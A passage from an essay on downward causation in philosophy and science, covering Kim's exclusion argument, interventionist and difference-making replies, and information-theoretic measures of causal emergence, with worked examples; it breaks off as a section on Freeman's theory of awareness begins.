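Whether a constraint is a cause depends on what does the constraining. Rails constrain a train, and they pass the intervention test because an engineer who moves them will send the train somewhere else. But the rails are separate from the train, whereas the organisation that supposedly constrains the parts of a whole is an arrangement of those same parts.

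Mark Bickhard's essay *Emergence* (2000) points out that the laws for particles yield no predictions without information about how the particles are arranged. The higher level makes a difference to what happens if the arrangement is counted as part of it, but adds nothing if the arrangement is counted as part of the lower level. Bickhard regards this choice as partly a matter of stipulation. If so, someone can claim that arrangement matters without disagreeing with any reductionist.

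### Causation within levels, constitution between them

Craver and Bechtel (2007), in *Top-down causation without top-down causes*, propose a way to keep scientists' claims about wholes and parts without accepting causes that cross levels. They argue that every intelligible claim of this kind combines causation within a level with constitution between levels. Constitution, the only relation they accept between levels, means that the parts and their activities, suitably organised, make up the whole and what it does. They call the combination a mechanistically mediated effect.

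Take the claim that running makes muscle cells burn more sugar. Running is something a person does and burning sugar is something her cells do, so the claim sounds like downward causation. On Craver and Bechtel's account it breaks down as follows:

- A starting gun causes the person to run, which is causation at the level of people and guns.
- Her running consists partly of the contraction of her muscle fibres, which is constitution.
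- Contraction uses up ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. The products of spent ATP speed up the enzymes that break down sugar. This is causation among molecules.

Running does not influence the muscle contraction, because the contraction is part of the running. It is still true that running makes her cells burn sugar, but this is shorthand for a longer causal explanation. The account also fits experiments. A physiologist who puts someone on a treadmill and samples her muscles intervenes on the whole and observes the parts, but the treadmill affects the muscles only through nerve signals and contractions.

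After reading this, the economist Hodgson stopped using the term "reconstitutive downward causation" for his theory that institutions reshape the habits and preferences of the people who live under them. His examples had always worked through incentives and constraints on individuals, so he kept the theory and now writes of "reconstitutive downward effects".

In *Mind Causality*, the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls (2021) reaches a similar view of the brain. He holds that mental and neural events are one process described at different levels, and that they happen at the same time, so they are related by supervenience rather than causation. He therefore adds two conditions to the intervention test. A cause must come before its effect, on a scale of about ten milliseconds in the brain, and the two must belong to the same level of explanation.

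The timing condition rules out the same-instant reading, but the level condition is harder to justify. Taken literally, it implies that a cell's voltage can't cause changes in what the cell's ion channels do, yet the claim that it does is among the best-established causal claims in neuroscience. Rolls could answer that the relevant cause is the electric field right at the channel, which is on the channel's scale. But he would then be using the causal facts to decide what belongs to which level, and the condition would no longer exclude much.

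Craver and Bechtel face a related difficulty, since their account is only as clear as the idea of a higher-level mechanism. In *Explicating Top-Down Causation Using Networks and Dynamics*, Bechtel (2016) concedes that the earlier paper didn't specify well enough when a set of entities makes up such a mechanism. He now looks for modules in maps of biological networks.

### Kim's exclusion argument

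Craver and Bechtel assume that a starting gun can make a person run, and that higher-level things cause one another at their own level. Kim argued that even these assumptions are open to doubt. He was arguing against non-reductive physicalism, the view that mental properties are distinct from the physical properties they depend on and still cause things.

Suppose that Ann's fear of a dog, M, causes her decision to leave, M*. Corry (2013), in *Emerging from the Causal Drain*, sets out the premises that Kim used in various versions of the argument:

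1. **Supervenience.** Whenever someone has a mental property, she has at that moment some physical property that guarantees it, given the laws of nature. Ann's fear has a physical base P in her brain, and her decision has a base P*.
2. **Distinctness.** The fear is not identical with P.
3. **Completeness of physics.** If a physical event has a cause at a certain time, it has a physical cause at that time.
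4. **Exclusion.** No event has more than one sufficient cause at a given time, unless it is overdetermined. A window is overdetermined to break if two stones hit it at once and either would have been enough.
5. **No systematic overdetermination.** Mental causes do not routinely come paired with separate physical causes that would have done the same job anyway.

Kim's first step uses supervenience to show that mental causes must act downward. P* guarantees the decision, whatever happened beforehand, so he argued that the fear can bring about the decision only by bringing about P*. He compared this to making a painting more beautiful, which a painter can do only by changing the paint. Causation between mental states therefore requires downward causation of the delayed kind.

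In the second step, completeness implies that P* has a physical cause at the time of the fear, and P is the obvious candidate. P* then has two sufficient causes, the fear and P, which are distinct by premise 2. By premise 5, this isn't a case like the two stones, so by premise 4 we must reject one of them as a cause. If we rejected P, we would still need another physical cause. Kim concluded that the fear either causes nothing or is identical with a physical state, and he wanted his readers to choose identity.

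Kim's argument mainly targets the delayed reading of downward causation. The same-instant reading fails without it, because a whole would have to cause a condition for its own existence. On the delayed reading, supervenience implies that the whole has a physical base at the earlier time, which competes with it as a cause of the part's later change. Completeness guarantees that this change has a physical cause, and the last two premises rule out the whole as an additional cause.

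Completeness alone rules out wholes that change the laws for their parts. If a whole merely constrains its parts, Kim's argument applies only when the constraint is something more than the parts' arrangement, which already belongs to P. The argument doesn't apply to rails, containers and food supplies, because they aren't made of the things they affect. Nor does it apply to Campbell's selection across generations, understood as a relation between jaws and later DNA, although it might still apply to the jaw itself if its leverage and its molecules are treated as competing causes.

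### Objections to the steps

In *Does Same-Level Causation Entail Downward Causation?* (2015), Neil Campbell (not the Campbell of the 1974 paper) objects to the first step. Kim supported that step with the example of a lump of bronze. Its present microstructure guarantees that it is yellow, so its colour a moment ago seems irrelevant. Neil Campbell answers that the two explanations don't compete, because the microstructure determines the colour without causing it, while the earlier state of the bronze causes the later one. If Ann's fear and P* also explain her decision in these different ways, the fear need not cause the decision by causing P*.

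He is right that Kim gave little argument for the rivalry, but a weaker form of the conclusion still holds. Anyone who brings about Ann's decision also brings about a brain state that guarantees it, so if changing her fear changes her decision, it changes her brain. Corry adds that most people who believe in mental causes already think intentions move arms, which is downward causation whatever one thinks about the bronze example.

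Corry's own objection concerns the second step. Kim often argued that P must be a cause of P* because P is sufficient for the fear and the fear is sufficient for P*. If causation is just sufficiency under the laws of nature, this reasoning also makes P a cause of the fear. P, the fear and P* would then form a causal chain, and Kim never meant exclusion to apply to chains. For example, throwing a brick and the brick's hitting the window can both be sufficient causes of the window's breaking.

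Kim could require causes to come before their effects, which would stop P from causing the fear because the two are simultaneous. But this requirement doesn't rule out an effect having several earlier sufficient conditions. Defining causes as conditions without which the effect wouldn't have happened doesn't help either, because effects usually have many such conditions, as when a match needs both a strike and oxygen to light. Corry concludes that any notion of causation strong enough to support exclusion is too strong for the step that makes P a cause.

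The version that relies on completeness avoids this problem because the premise directly supplies a physical cause. *The chances of higher-level causation* (Kertész, 2019) reviews the evidence for completeness. Energy is conserved, physicists have traced many apparently special forces back to a few fundamental ones, and physiologists have found nothing in the body that requires others. But Corry points out that the premise begs the question against emergentists, who think that complex wholes have causal powers of their own. C. D. Broad defended such a view in 1925, proposing basic laws that apply only to wholes. His position is consistent, but it should lead us to expect particles in a living brain to move differently, at least sometimes, than particle physics predicts, and nobody has observed this.

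Kim answered objections about sufficiency and dependence by saying that he meant something stronger by causation. For him, a cause produces its effect, for instance by passing energy or momentum to it. Exclusion then sounds more plausible, because if one source supplies all the energy, there is none left for another to supply. Kertész argues that this is the wrong notion of causation and that causes are things that make a difference. The brain gives some support to that view, because when inhibitory cells fall silent, the cells they were holding back may fire faster, even though silence transfers no energy.

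### Whether chemistry and biology lose their causes too

Kim's argument applies to any property that depends on something more basic, not just to Ann's fear. Many critics have complained that it would therefore leave physics as the only science that names causes. The philosophers Richard Campbell and Bickhard make this complaint in *Physicalism, Emergence and Downward Causation*, using the example of a sleeping pill. The pill's chemical properties underlie its power to make people sleepy, and on Kim's reasoning only the chemical properties cause the sleepiness. But chemical properties depend in turn on more basic ones. Ned Block (2003) asked what would happen if there were no lowest level. Causal powers would then drain away forever, and nothing would cause anything.

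One of Kim's several answers was to use "physical" in a wide sense that includes chemistry and biology, so that completeness doesn't favour particle physics over them. On its own this looks like relabelling, because one could restate the premises for particle physics alone.

His better answer was to separate two relations that people confuse. The first is between properties of one object, such as a pill's power to make people sleepy and the chemistry behind that power. The second is between properties of a whole and properties of its parts, such as a table's mass and the masses of its molecules. Exclusion applies to the first relation, where the two properties compete as causes. It doesn't transfer the table's causal powers to its molecules, because a ten-kilogram table can do things that no molecule can. Having parts of certain kinds in a certain arrangement is a property of the whole, and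 Kim accepted that such properties are causes.

Kim relied on identity for properties like the power to make people sleepy. If a property is defined by what it does, and chemists find the state that does it in a given pill, then in that pill the property is that state. Because they are the same cause, there is no second cause to exclude, and no causal power drains to a lower level. He thought that most properties in the sciences, and many mental ones, would turn out this way, with conscious experience as the main exception.

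This protects acids, genes and jaws from the argument, but it also means that a property that different states produce in different cases breaks up into several properties. Generalisations about sleeping pills then become generalisations about a mixed collection. Kim accepted that. His answer also concedes to the other side that a whole can affect its parts later, if "the whole" means the complete arrangement of those parts, but he denied that it has any causal power beyond that arrangement.

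Richard Campbell and Bickhard argue that quantum field theory contains no basic particles, only organised processes, so there is no bottom level where all causation could take place and no reason to treat organisation as secondary. They may be right about the physics, but Kim's argument doesn't obviously depend on particles. P could be a state of a quantum field, and Ann's fear would still supervene on it.

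### The pigeon and the scarlet card

Another group of replies starts from the idea that a cause makes a difference to its effect. Stephen Yablo (1992) imagined a pigeon trained to peck at anything red. It is shown a scarlet card and pecks. Being scarlet guarantees being red, much as a physical base guarantees a mental property. On Kim's view, we would expect the more specific property, being scarlet, to cause the pecking.

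Christian List and Peter Menzies (2009) argue that it doesn't. On their definition, a property makes a difference to an effect if the effect would occur were the property present and would not occur were it absent. Red passes. Scarlet fails, because if the card hadn't been scarlet it might easily have been crimson, and the pigeon would have pecked anyway. With four cards, scarlet, crimson, blue and green, held up equally often, the figures are:

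| Property | Chance of a peck if present | Chance of a peck if absent |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 |
| Scarlet | 1 | 1/3 |

The higher-level property is now the cause, and it excludes the lower-level one instead of being excluded by it. Which property is the cause depends on the facts. If the pigeon pecks only at scarlet, scarlet raises the chance of pecking from 0 to 1, whereas red raises it only from 0 to 1/2, so scarlet is the cause. List and Menzies say that a higher-level property excludes its base when the effect is insensitive to how the property is realised. Ann's fear would meet this condition if she would still have decided to leave if a few neurons had fired differently but she had been just as afraid.

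Woodward makes a similar point in terms of interventions. Once someone has set the higher-level variable, changing the lower-level details makes no difference to the effect as long as that variable stays the same. A balloon bursts when the gas inside is hot enough, and it doesn't matter which molecules are moving fastest.

Kertész agrees that difference-making is the right approach, but thinks List and Menzies expect too much from it. Suppose the experimenter owns only a scarlet card and a blue one. If the card hadn't been scarlet, it would have been blue, so scarlet makes as much difference as red, and both count as causes. In general, the result depends on what would have been there instead. Kertész also argues that List and Menzies tacitly treat a brain state as a specific way of having a mental state, as scarlet is a specific way of being red, and he doubts this comparison. He concludes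 that a higher-level property is the only cause less often than they claim.

Kim could reply that light of a particular wavelength struck the pigeon's eye and produced the peck. That is true, and List and Menzies can agree, because producing an effect and making a difference to it are different relations. But someone who wants to predict whether the pigeon will peck at a new card needs to know that it pecks at red ones.

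### Baumgartner's objection

In 2009 the philosopher Michael Baumgartner argued that Woodward's own definition of an intervention rules out this kind of reply. An intervention on X must leave the other causes of Y as they are, except those on the path through X. Suppose X is Ann's fear and Y is the later brain state P*. The earlier brain state P is a cause of P*, and it is not on a path from the fear to P*, because the fear doesn't cause its own base. An intervention would therefore have to change the fear while keeping P fixed, which supervenience makes impossible. If no intervention on the fear is possible, the fear causes nothing by the intervention test. Baumgartner thus reached Kim's conclusion without assuming that an event can't have two sufficient causes.

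Woodward answered in 2015 that his conditions were never meant for variables related in this way, and he revised them. Experimenters keep other causes fixed so that they don't credit X with something else's effect, as with the pill that helps only because patients expect it to. P isn't independent of X in that way. Nobody would test whether heating a gas bursts a balloon by heating the gas while keeping the speed of every molecule the same. Under the revised conditions, an experimenter has to fix only causes that can vary independently of X, and an intervention on Ann's fear counts as an intervention on its base too.

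Baumgartner replies that any experiment that changes the fear now also changes P, so no result could show that the fear contributed anything. The data would be the same if P alone caused the effect. Philosophers call an intervention "fat-handed" when it changes several relevant variables at once, without changing one through another.

*Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms* (2015) uses the same idea to remove a tension in Craver's work. Craver tests whether a part belongs to a mechanism by changing the part to see whether the whole changes, and vice versa. This looks just like Woodward's test for causation, but Craver denies that wholes and parts cause each other. According to the article, these interventions are fat-handed. For example, putting a person on a treadmill changes her running and her muscle contractions together, because the contractions make up the running.

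Baumgartner is right that no experiment can separate the fear from its base, but he seems to me too quick to conclude that the fear causes nothing. Experiments can still test whether the higher-level variable captures what matters for the effect. One can often change the parts while holding the whole fixed, even though nobody can change the whole while holding all its parts fixed. If the effect stays the same, the higher-level variable captures what matters for it, and if the effect changes, some of the detail matters as well.

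Woodward's revision helps only the delayed reading. A whole and its parts can't vary independently at the same instant, so he doesn't count either as a cause of the other at that instant.

### The positions applied to oscillators

Kuramoto's oscillators make the differences between these positions easier to see, because the order parameter r and the average phase ψ are exact functions of the individual phases. Suppose all the oscillators in two very large populations have the same natural frequency. In population A, half the oscillators are at 0 degrees and half at 90. In population B, about 85% are at 45 degrees and the other 15% are at 225. Both populations have an r of about 0.71 and an average phase of 45 degrees. An oscillator added at 30 degrees to either population would be pulled forward by K × 0.71 × sin 15°, or about 0.18K.

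On the same-instant reading, r would have to set the newcomer's phase at the same moment as that phase helps define r. The model contains no such influence. On the delayed reading, the current values of r and ψ affect the newcomer's phase a moment later, which matches the rewritten equation. On the constraint reading, the synchronised population keeps the newcomer from drifting away. This is also true, but the pull that restrains it comes from the other oscillators.

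Craver and Bechtel would say that the other oscillators cause the newcomer to speed up and that all the phases together constitute r. On their view, "synchrony pulled it in" fairly summarizes a mechanistically mediated effect. Kim would say that the phases and the laws of the model are sufficient for the newcomer's motion, so r is not an additional cause. He needn't call r powerless, because in each population its value is nothing more than the arrangement of the phases, which does have effects. Baumgartner would add that nobody can test what r does by itself.

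They all predict the same motion, so no recording of the oscillators could settle their dispute. The difference-making view, by contrast, can be tested. If r and ψ are what make the difference to the newcomer's motion, then replacing population A with population B should not change how it moves. This is exactly right for the immediate pull, so List, Menzies and Woodward can say that r and ψ make the difference to how fast the newcomer moves now, and that the finer arrangement of the other phases doesn't.

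It is wrong for what happens next. The two halves of population A attract each other and merge, so r rises towards 1. In population B, the two groups are exactly opposite and exert no pull on each other, so r stays at about 0.71 until something disturbs the balance. The pulls on the newcomers soon differ between the two populations because of details that r and ψ leave out. For the later motion, the arrangement is part of the cause even on the difference-making view. This divergence doesn't occur in the special class of states for which Ott and Antonsen derived an equation for r alone.

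## Measuring the influence of a whole on its parts

On the difference-making view, whether red or scarlet causes the pigeon's peck depends on two probabilities. Some researchers have extended this idea and tried to calculate how strongly a system's states determine what happens next at each level of description. Others have tried to calculate how much a whole influences one of its parts. Anyone can work out these numbers by hand for small systems, which is a good way to learn what they measure.

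### Effective information

The neuroscientists Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi published the first theory of this kind in 2013. It uses effective information, a quantity Tononi had introduced in his work on consciousness. *When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) defines this quantity by a procedure. An experimenter sets a system to each of its possible states equally often, lets it run for one step each time and records the result. Effective information is how much the result reveals, on average, about which state the experimenter set. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

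In a system with four states, states 1, 2 and 3 each lead to one of those three with equal probability, and state 4 always leads to itself. If an experimenter picks the starting state at random, with equal chances, an observer begins with 2 bits of uncertainty about which state was picked. A quarter of the time, the next state is 4, so the starting state must have been 4 and no uncertainty remains. Otherwise, states 1, 2 and 3 are equally likely to have been the starting state, which leaves log₂3 = 1.58 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.75 × 1.58 = 1.19 bits, so the next state reveals 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits about the starting state.

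Coarse-graining groups detailed states into fewer higher-level ones. Here, states 1, 2 and 3 become a single state A, and state 4 becomes B. A is always followed by A, and B by B, so if the experimenter sets A and B equally often, the result shows exactly which one was set, and the effective information is 1 bit. This is an increase of 0.19 bits, and Hoel calls such an increase causal emergence. *Dynamical Reversibility and A New Theory of Causal Emergence based on SVD* (2024) gives the same figures.

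Grouping states can raise effective information because effective information is the product of a system's size and its effectiveness. Size is log₂ of the number of states. Effectiveness runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when every state leads with certainty to a different successor. The four-state description has a size of 2 and an effectiveness of 0.41, while the grouped one has a size of 1 and an effectiveness of 1. With seven wandering states instead of three, the effective information of the detailed description drops to just over half a bit, while that of the grouped description is still 1 bit.

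Effectiveness also falls, even without randomness, when several states lead to the same successor, because the earlier state can't be inferred from the later one. Hoel describes a deterministic network of six AND gates whose effective information rises from 2.43 bits to 3 after grouping. But if each state leads with certainty to a different successor, grouping can only lose information.

Hoel's argument for treating this as a fact about causes resembles the argument about the scarlet card. Someone could predict a thermostat's reading from the exact positions and speeds of the particles in a room, but the reading required only the temperature and not that exact arrangement, since countless others would have produced it. In the original theory, the level with the most effective information was the one that mattered causally, which reversed Kim's exclusion argument.

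### Where the extra 0.19 bits come from

Grouping the states of the four-state system raises the measured influence from 0.81 bits to 1 bit only because it changes how often the experimenter sets each state. The system itself stays the same, and the grouped probabilities can be calculated from the detailed ones. Setting all four states equally often puts the system in A three-quarters of the time, whereas setting A and B equally often puts it there half the time. If the experimenter keeps choosing A three-quarters of the time, the grouped system also gives 0.81 bits. If the experimenter sets states 1, 2 and 3 with probability 1/6 each and state 4 with probability 1/2, the detailed system also gives 1 bit.

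Hoel's critics have concentrated on this choice. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson criticized the theory in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, and Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee argued in 2022 that the equal probabilities are added from outside the system under study.

Hoel's 2016 paper, which came before both criticisms, contains a possible defence based on Claude Shannon's theory of communication. A noisy channel's capacity is the most information it can carry with the best choice of inputs, and engineers use codes to approach it. Hoel argues that a system likewise has a causal capacity, and that a good grouping works like a code that makes full use of it. The mathematics is right, and in the example the grouping reaches the capacity of 1 bit. But the detailed system has the same capacity, which the experimenter can reach by setting state 4 half the time.

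Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, replies to the critics that if interventions had to match across levels, nobody could assess a light switch without weighting its positions by the number of atoms involved. This is a fair point about good experiments, since an electrician is right to test "on" and "off" equally often, but choosing interventions this way doesn't give group A any power over the next state that its members lack.

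Eberhardt and Lee also object to how Hoel groups states. He defines setting a group as the average of setting each of its members. Suppose that state 3 now always moves to state 4. Setting A by putting the system in state 1 or 2 then always keeps it in A at the next step, while putting it in state 3 always takes it out. Hoel's average gives a 1/3 chance of leaving A, which is wrong for every member of the group. The intervention "set A" is therefore ambiguous until someone specifies how to do it. Another problem Eberhardt and Lee found is that dropping a variable before grouping states can produce a different model from dropping it afterwards.

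Hoel's 2025 theory avoids the ambiguity by rejecting groupings that have it. He starts the system in every possible state, follows the detailed and grouped versions for five steps, and rejects the grouping if their probabilities differ at all. The grouping with the altered state 3 fails this test, but many useful approximations would fail it too. For example, describing two populations of oscillators only by their synchrony r and average phase ψ would fail in cases like the one where two populations with equal values soon diverged.

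### Causal Emergence 2.0

The revised theory replaces effective information with two simpler quantities. The sufficiency of a cause is the probability of the effect given the cause. Its necessity is 1 minus the probability of the effect when the system starts in some other state. In the four-state system, the step from 1 to 2 has a sufficiency of 1/3. The probability of reaching 2 from one of the other three states is 2/9, so the necessity is 7/9. For the step from state 4 to itself, both are 1. Hoel adds the two and subtracts 1, which gives an average of 1/3 across the detailed system and 1 for the grouped one. He also uses an informational version of this score, which equals effectiveness.

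The other change is that Hoel no longer picks a single best level. He merges states in stages and credits each stage with the improvement it brings. Merging states 1 and 2 raises the effectiveness from 0.41 to 0.58, and adding state 3 raises it to 1, so the two stages contribute 0.17 and 0.42, and the detailed level contributes the original 0.41. Hoel measures how evenly the gains are spread over the stages and calls the result emergent complexity. Here it is 0.87 bits out of a possible 1. In his own comparison of two eight-state systems, the one with structure at intermediate levels scored 2.07 bits and the other 1.67. He acknowledges that the theory follows a single sequence of mergers and doesn't yet combine the many possible ones.

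Hoel considers the new theory much less dependent on the choice of interventions. He cites *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (Comolatti and Hoel, 2022), which examined a dozen measures from philosophy, psychology, statistics and other fields. All were built from sufficiency and necessity or their informational versions, and all showed cases of causal emergence.

Hoel's main demonstration uses a system with eight states in two groups of four, which moves at random among the states of the group it starts in. Effective information is 1 bit both before and after each group is treated as a single state, so there is no emergence under the 2013 theory. There is a lot under the new theory, because effectiveness rises from 1/3 to 1. The interventions at the two levels match in this case, so Eberhardt and Lee's first objection doesn't apply.

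But the information is also the same at both levels, at 1 bit. Effectiveness is that information divided by the size of the system, which is 3 bits for eight states and 1 bit for two, so it rises only because the divisor is smaller. Sufficiency rises for a related reason, because a system is more likely to land somewhere in a group of four states than on one particular member. This higher probability is not evidence about the group's causal powers.

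Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, asks whether Hoel's measure is about causation and whether it is about emergence. It is about causation in the interventionist sense, since it compares the results of setting different states. It also picks out something real. Grouping state 1 with state 4 and state 2 with state 3 yields only 0.08 bits, because those pairs have nothing in common, whereas states 1, 2 and 3 are interchangeable. The measure therefore helps to find details that an experimenter can safely ignore. Calling this "emergence" overstates it, at least if the word suggests that the higher level adds something to what happens. Hoel accepts that the higher levels in his models are fully reducible, but he holds that they contribute additional causal power, because the gains in sufficiency and necessity exist only at those levels. In the systems described here, though,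 the gains come from the choice of interventions and the smaller number of states, while what the system does stays the same.

### Information that no single part carries

Effective information compares levels but does not measure influence from one level to another. *Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) proposed a measure of downward causation based on partial information decomposition, a method for sorting the information that several sources provide about a target. Redundant information is available from more than one source, unique information from only one, and synergistic information only from several sources together.

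Suppose a system consists of several bits, each 0 or 1 at random. At the next step, the first bit records whether the number of 1s was even, and the others take new random values. Someone who knows all the old bits can predict the new first bit perfectly, but if even one is missing, they can only guess. On Rosas and colleagues' definition, a feature of the whole exerts downward causation if it gives information about a part's future that no single part gives, as the evenness of the number of 1s does here.

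They distinguish this from causal decoupling, in which a feature of the whole predicts its own future but not that of any part. They say such a feature has "a life of its own". In their example, all the bits take new random values, yet the number of 1s tends to stay even if it was even and odd if it was odd.

A whole can have less influence on its parts than it seems to. In a system of randomly updated bits, for example, whether the number of 1s is even may depend on the previous state. If the new bits were random independently of each other, that number would be even half the time, whatever the previous state, so something has to coordinate them. One bit might adjust to the others before the step is over, or they might all respond to a common signal. The table of probabilities from one step to the next leaves out this coordination, so the parts seem not to influence one another.

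The definition also has a limit. Rosas and colleagues express supervenience by requiring that a feature of the whole add nothing to the prediction once someone knows the complete state of all the parts. The feature's information is therefore irreducible only in comparison with the parts taken one at a time, or in groups up to some chosen size. Kim's argument compared the whole with all of its parts and their arrangement, and in that comparison the feature adds nothing. Rosas and colleagues have shown that supervenience is compatible with this kind of irreducibility, which is a weaker claim than the one Kim denied.

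### Subtracting the separate influences

A definition from 2026 is easier to calculate. Yang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality*, set all the parts at random, independently and with equal probabilities, so that no two parts carry the same information. They define the downward causation on part j as the effective information from the whole system X to that part's next state, minus the effective information from each part separately:

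DCⱼ = EI(X → Xⱼ′) − Σᵢ EI(Xᵢ → Xⱼ′)

An exclusive-or gate, which outputs 1 if its two inputs differ, illustrates the formula. Together the inputs determine the output, so they give 1 bit of information about it. Either input alone leaves the output equally likely to be 0 or 1, so it gives no information. The score is therefore 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit.

An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, which happens a quarter of the time if the inputs are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Together, the inputs determine the output, so they give all 0.81 bits of its information. If one input is 0, the output is 0, but if that input is 1, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Knowing one input therefore leaves half a bit of uncertainty on average, so each input alone gives 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 bits. The score is the information the inputs give together minus what each gives alone,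 or 0.81 − 0.31 − 0.31 = 0.19 bits.

The same calculation works for other rules:

| Output | Bits from both inputs | Bits from each input alone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | 1 | 0 and 0 | 1 |
| AND | 0.81 | 0.31 and 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Sum of the inputs (0, 1 or 2) | 1.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Copy of the first input | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 |

A staircase light with a switch at each end works as an exclusive-or gate. The position of one switch alone doesn't show whether the light is on, but flipping either switch while the other stays still always changes the light, so each switch is a cause by the intervention test. The formula gives each switch a separate influence of zero because the influence is calculated with the other switch varying at random, which hides the effect. The two switches and their wiring fully account for the bit of "downward causation", so there is no further cause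 to find.

The sum is a more awkward case for the measure. If two people each decide whether to put a coin on a scale, their contributions to the reading add up, and neither coin changes the other's effect. The score is still half a bit, because someone who knows about only one coin can't work out the reading. A positive score therefore shows that the target depends on more than one source, but not that the sources interact, let alone that something besides the sources affects the target.

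The calculation also does not require the target to belong to the whole. In Yang and colleagues' definition, the gate's output is the next state of one of the parts, but the score would be the same if the output controlled a lamp outside the system. They also split the score into two terms. If the first part's next state is (X₁ AND X₂) XOR X₃, the score is 0.81 bits. Of this, 0.5 bits is what they call flexibility, the way the part's own state alters its response to the others, and 0.31 bits is synergy among the others. This split is a useful description of the rule, but each term still measures how the next state depends on three inputs.

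The score also depends on what one counts as a part. One can instead describe the staircase by whether the switches match and by the position of the lower switch. These two variables are as independent as the original ones and contain the same information. But the light now depends only on the first, so the score falls from 1 bit to zero, although the wiring is the same. Yang and colleagues show the same effect in a network of six elements. When they combine the elements in pairs, the synergy disappears and each pair just copies another. It seems reasonable to treat the switches as the real parts and "matching" as a contrived one, but such a choice is harder to justify for a brain, which scientists can divide into neurons, columns or regions.

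### A monkey's reach

Estimating a full decomposition for many variables requires far more data than most experiments provide. Rosas and colleagues therefore use a shortcut. They choose a feature V of the whole, measure how much information V gives about its own later value V′, and subtract what each part separately gives about V′:

Ψ = I(V; V′) − Σⱼ I(Xⱼ; V′)

Here I is the information that one quantity gives about another. A positive Ψ indicates causal emergence, but a negative Ψ is inconclusive because the sum counts information more than once if several parts share it.

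They applied this to recordings from a macaque reaching with its right arm. The parts were the signals from 64 electrodes on the surface of the left half of the brain. For V, they trained a statistical model to estimate the monkey's wrist position from those signals, and tested it on data not used in training. Ψ was 1.275 over an interval of 8 milliseconds and remained positive for intervals up to about a fifth of a second. V gave very little information about the later signal at any single electrode, 0.049 at most. The result points towards what they call decoupling rather than an influence of the whole on particular parts. They present it as a proof of concept.

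A positive Ψ does suggest that information about the movement is spread over many electrodes, but it is poor evidence for anything stronger. For comparison, if V is the sum of 64 independent signals, each with a bell-shaped distribution and a correlation of 0.99 with its own value 8 milliseconds earlier, then V gives about 2.8 bits of information about its own next value. The 64 signals taken separately give a total of about 0.7 bits about that value. Ψ is the difference, 2.1 bits, although no signal affects any other and V affects nothing. A wrist barely moves in 8 milliseconds, so a good estimate of its position will also predict its own next value well.

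The recordings were also purely observational, and Rosas and colleagues state that "causal" then means predictive, as in Granger's test. Another of their examples avoids this problem because its causes are known. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off by a fixed rule, and each cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its eight neighbours. Some patterns persist or travel across the grid. Rosas and colleagues set two such patterns facing each other on a grid of 225 cells, ran the rule 1,000 times and took the types of pattern present as V. Ψ was 0.58, which indicates emergence even though every change in the system has a complete local cause.

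Pigozzi and Levin (2026), in *Causal Architecture Dynamics Prior to Arrival of Self-replicators*, went beyond prediction and tried to manipulate a related measure. They simulated 100 clusters of molecules that grow, split and sometimes settle into a composition that they pass on to their descendants. The measure tended to be higher during this self-replication. After each split, Pigozzi and Levin tried every possible addition or removal of a molecule and made the change that raised the measure most. This made self-replicating compositions last longer, but not significantly more common. Choosing changes that lowered the measure made replication rarer and shorter-lived.

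This is better evidence than a correlation, but the intervention is fat-handed in the sense of Baumgartner's objection. Raising the measure requires changing the molecules, and particular molecules may help replication for chemical reasons. A stronger test would check whether replication responds in the same way to different molecular changes that have the same effect on the measure.

### Whether predicting every neuron leaves anything out

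All these calculations start from probabilities of what comes next, and a reductionist may feel that they miss the point, because a higher-level cause has nothing left to explain if someone can predict what every neuron will do. Grasso, Albantakis and colleagues (2021), in *Causal reductionism and causal structures*, answer that this confuses prediction with causation. Everyone in this debate should accept that one neuron's firing can perfectly predict another's without causing it if a third neuron drives both, just as a falling barometer reading can predict a storm without causing it.

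Their main example is meant to show that a complete neuron-by-neuron prediction can miss a cause. They simulate frogs that eat two kinds of small bug, one by jumping left and the other by jumping right. The frogs' predator is a super-bug, which consists of one bug of each kind joined at the tail, and they escape it by jumping over it. Grasso and colleagues compare three cases:

- One species has a left-bug neuron, a right-bug neuron and a third neuron that detects super-bugs.
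- A second species behaves identically with only the left-bug and right-bug neurons. A super-bug makes both fire, and the frog jumps over it.
- Two "half-frogs", each with a single neuron, happen to sit side by side in front of a super-bug. One leaps left and the other right, and both escape by luck.

In the first species, the super-bug causes one neuron to fire. In the second, examining the neurons one at a time shows only that the left half of the super-bug made one neuron fire and the right half the other. The same description fits the two half-frogs, which have no super-bug detector. Grasso and colleagues conclude that the reductionist misses a real cause in the second species and can't distinguish it from an accident. They want to count the pair of neurons as a mechanism in its own right, with the super-bug as its cause and the escape as its effect.

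The super-bug causes the second frog to jump over it. If a left-bug were there instead, the frog would jump left. The fact that each neuron already has a cause does not rule out the super-bug as a cause of the jump.

But a causal model of individual neurons can distinguish the second frog from the two half-frogs. In the first species, the left-bug neuron alone triggers the left motor neuron 80% of the time, whereas a super-bug triggers both motor neurons every time. The second species behaves the same way, so the two sides of its brain must interact somewhere. Silencing the right-bug neuron during an attack should therefore make the left motor neuron less reliable, whereas silencing one half-frog's neuron can't affect the other animal. The difference lies in the connections between neurons, which a reductionist can include in the model.

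The remaining question is whether the pair of neurons is a cause in addition to its two members and their connections. Grasso and colleagues count a group as a mechanism if its causes and effects can't be divided among its members. The pair meets that standard, and so do the two switches on the staircase. Kim could accept both results, because he never denied that parts in a particular arrangement can do what none of them does alone.

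## Circular causation in accounts of consciousness and volition

Several researchers have used circular causation to explain consciousness and volition (consciously choosing and starting one's own actions). A decision seems both to depend on neurons and to control what they do next, so a causal loop between the decision and the neurons is an attractive idea. Walter Freeman based such a theory on decades of brain recordings, mostly from animals.

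### Freeman's theory of awareness

Freeman (2000), in *Emotion is Essential to All Intentional Behaviors*, starts inside the brain instead of with a stimulus. When an animal sniffs for food, his theory describes the following steps:

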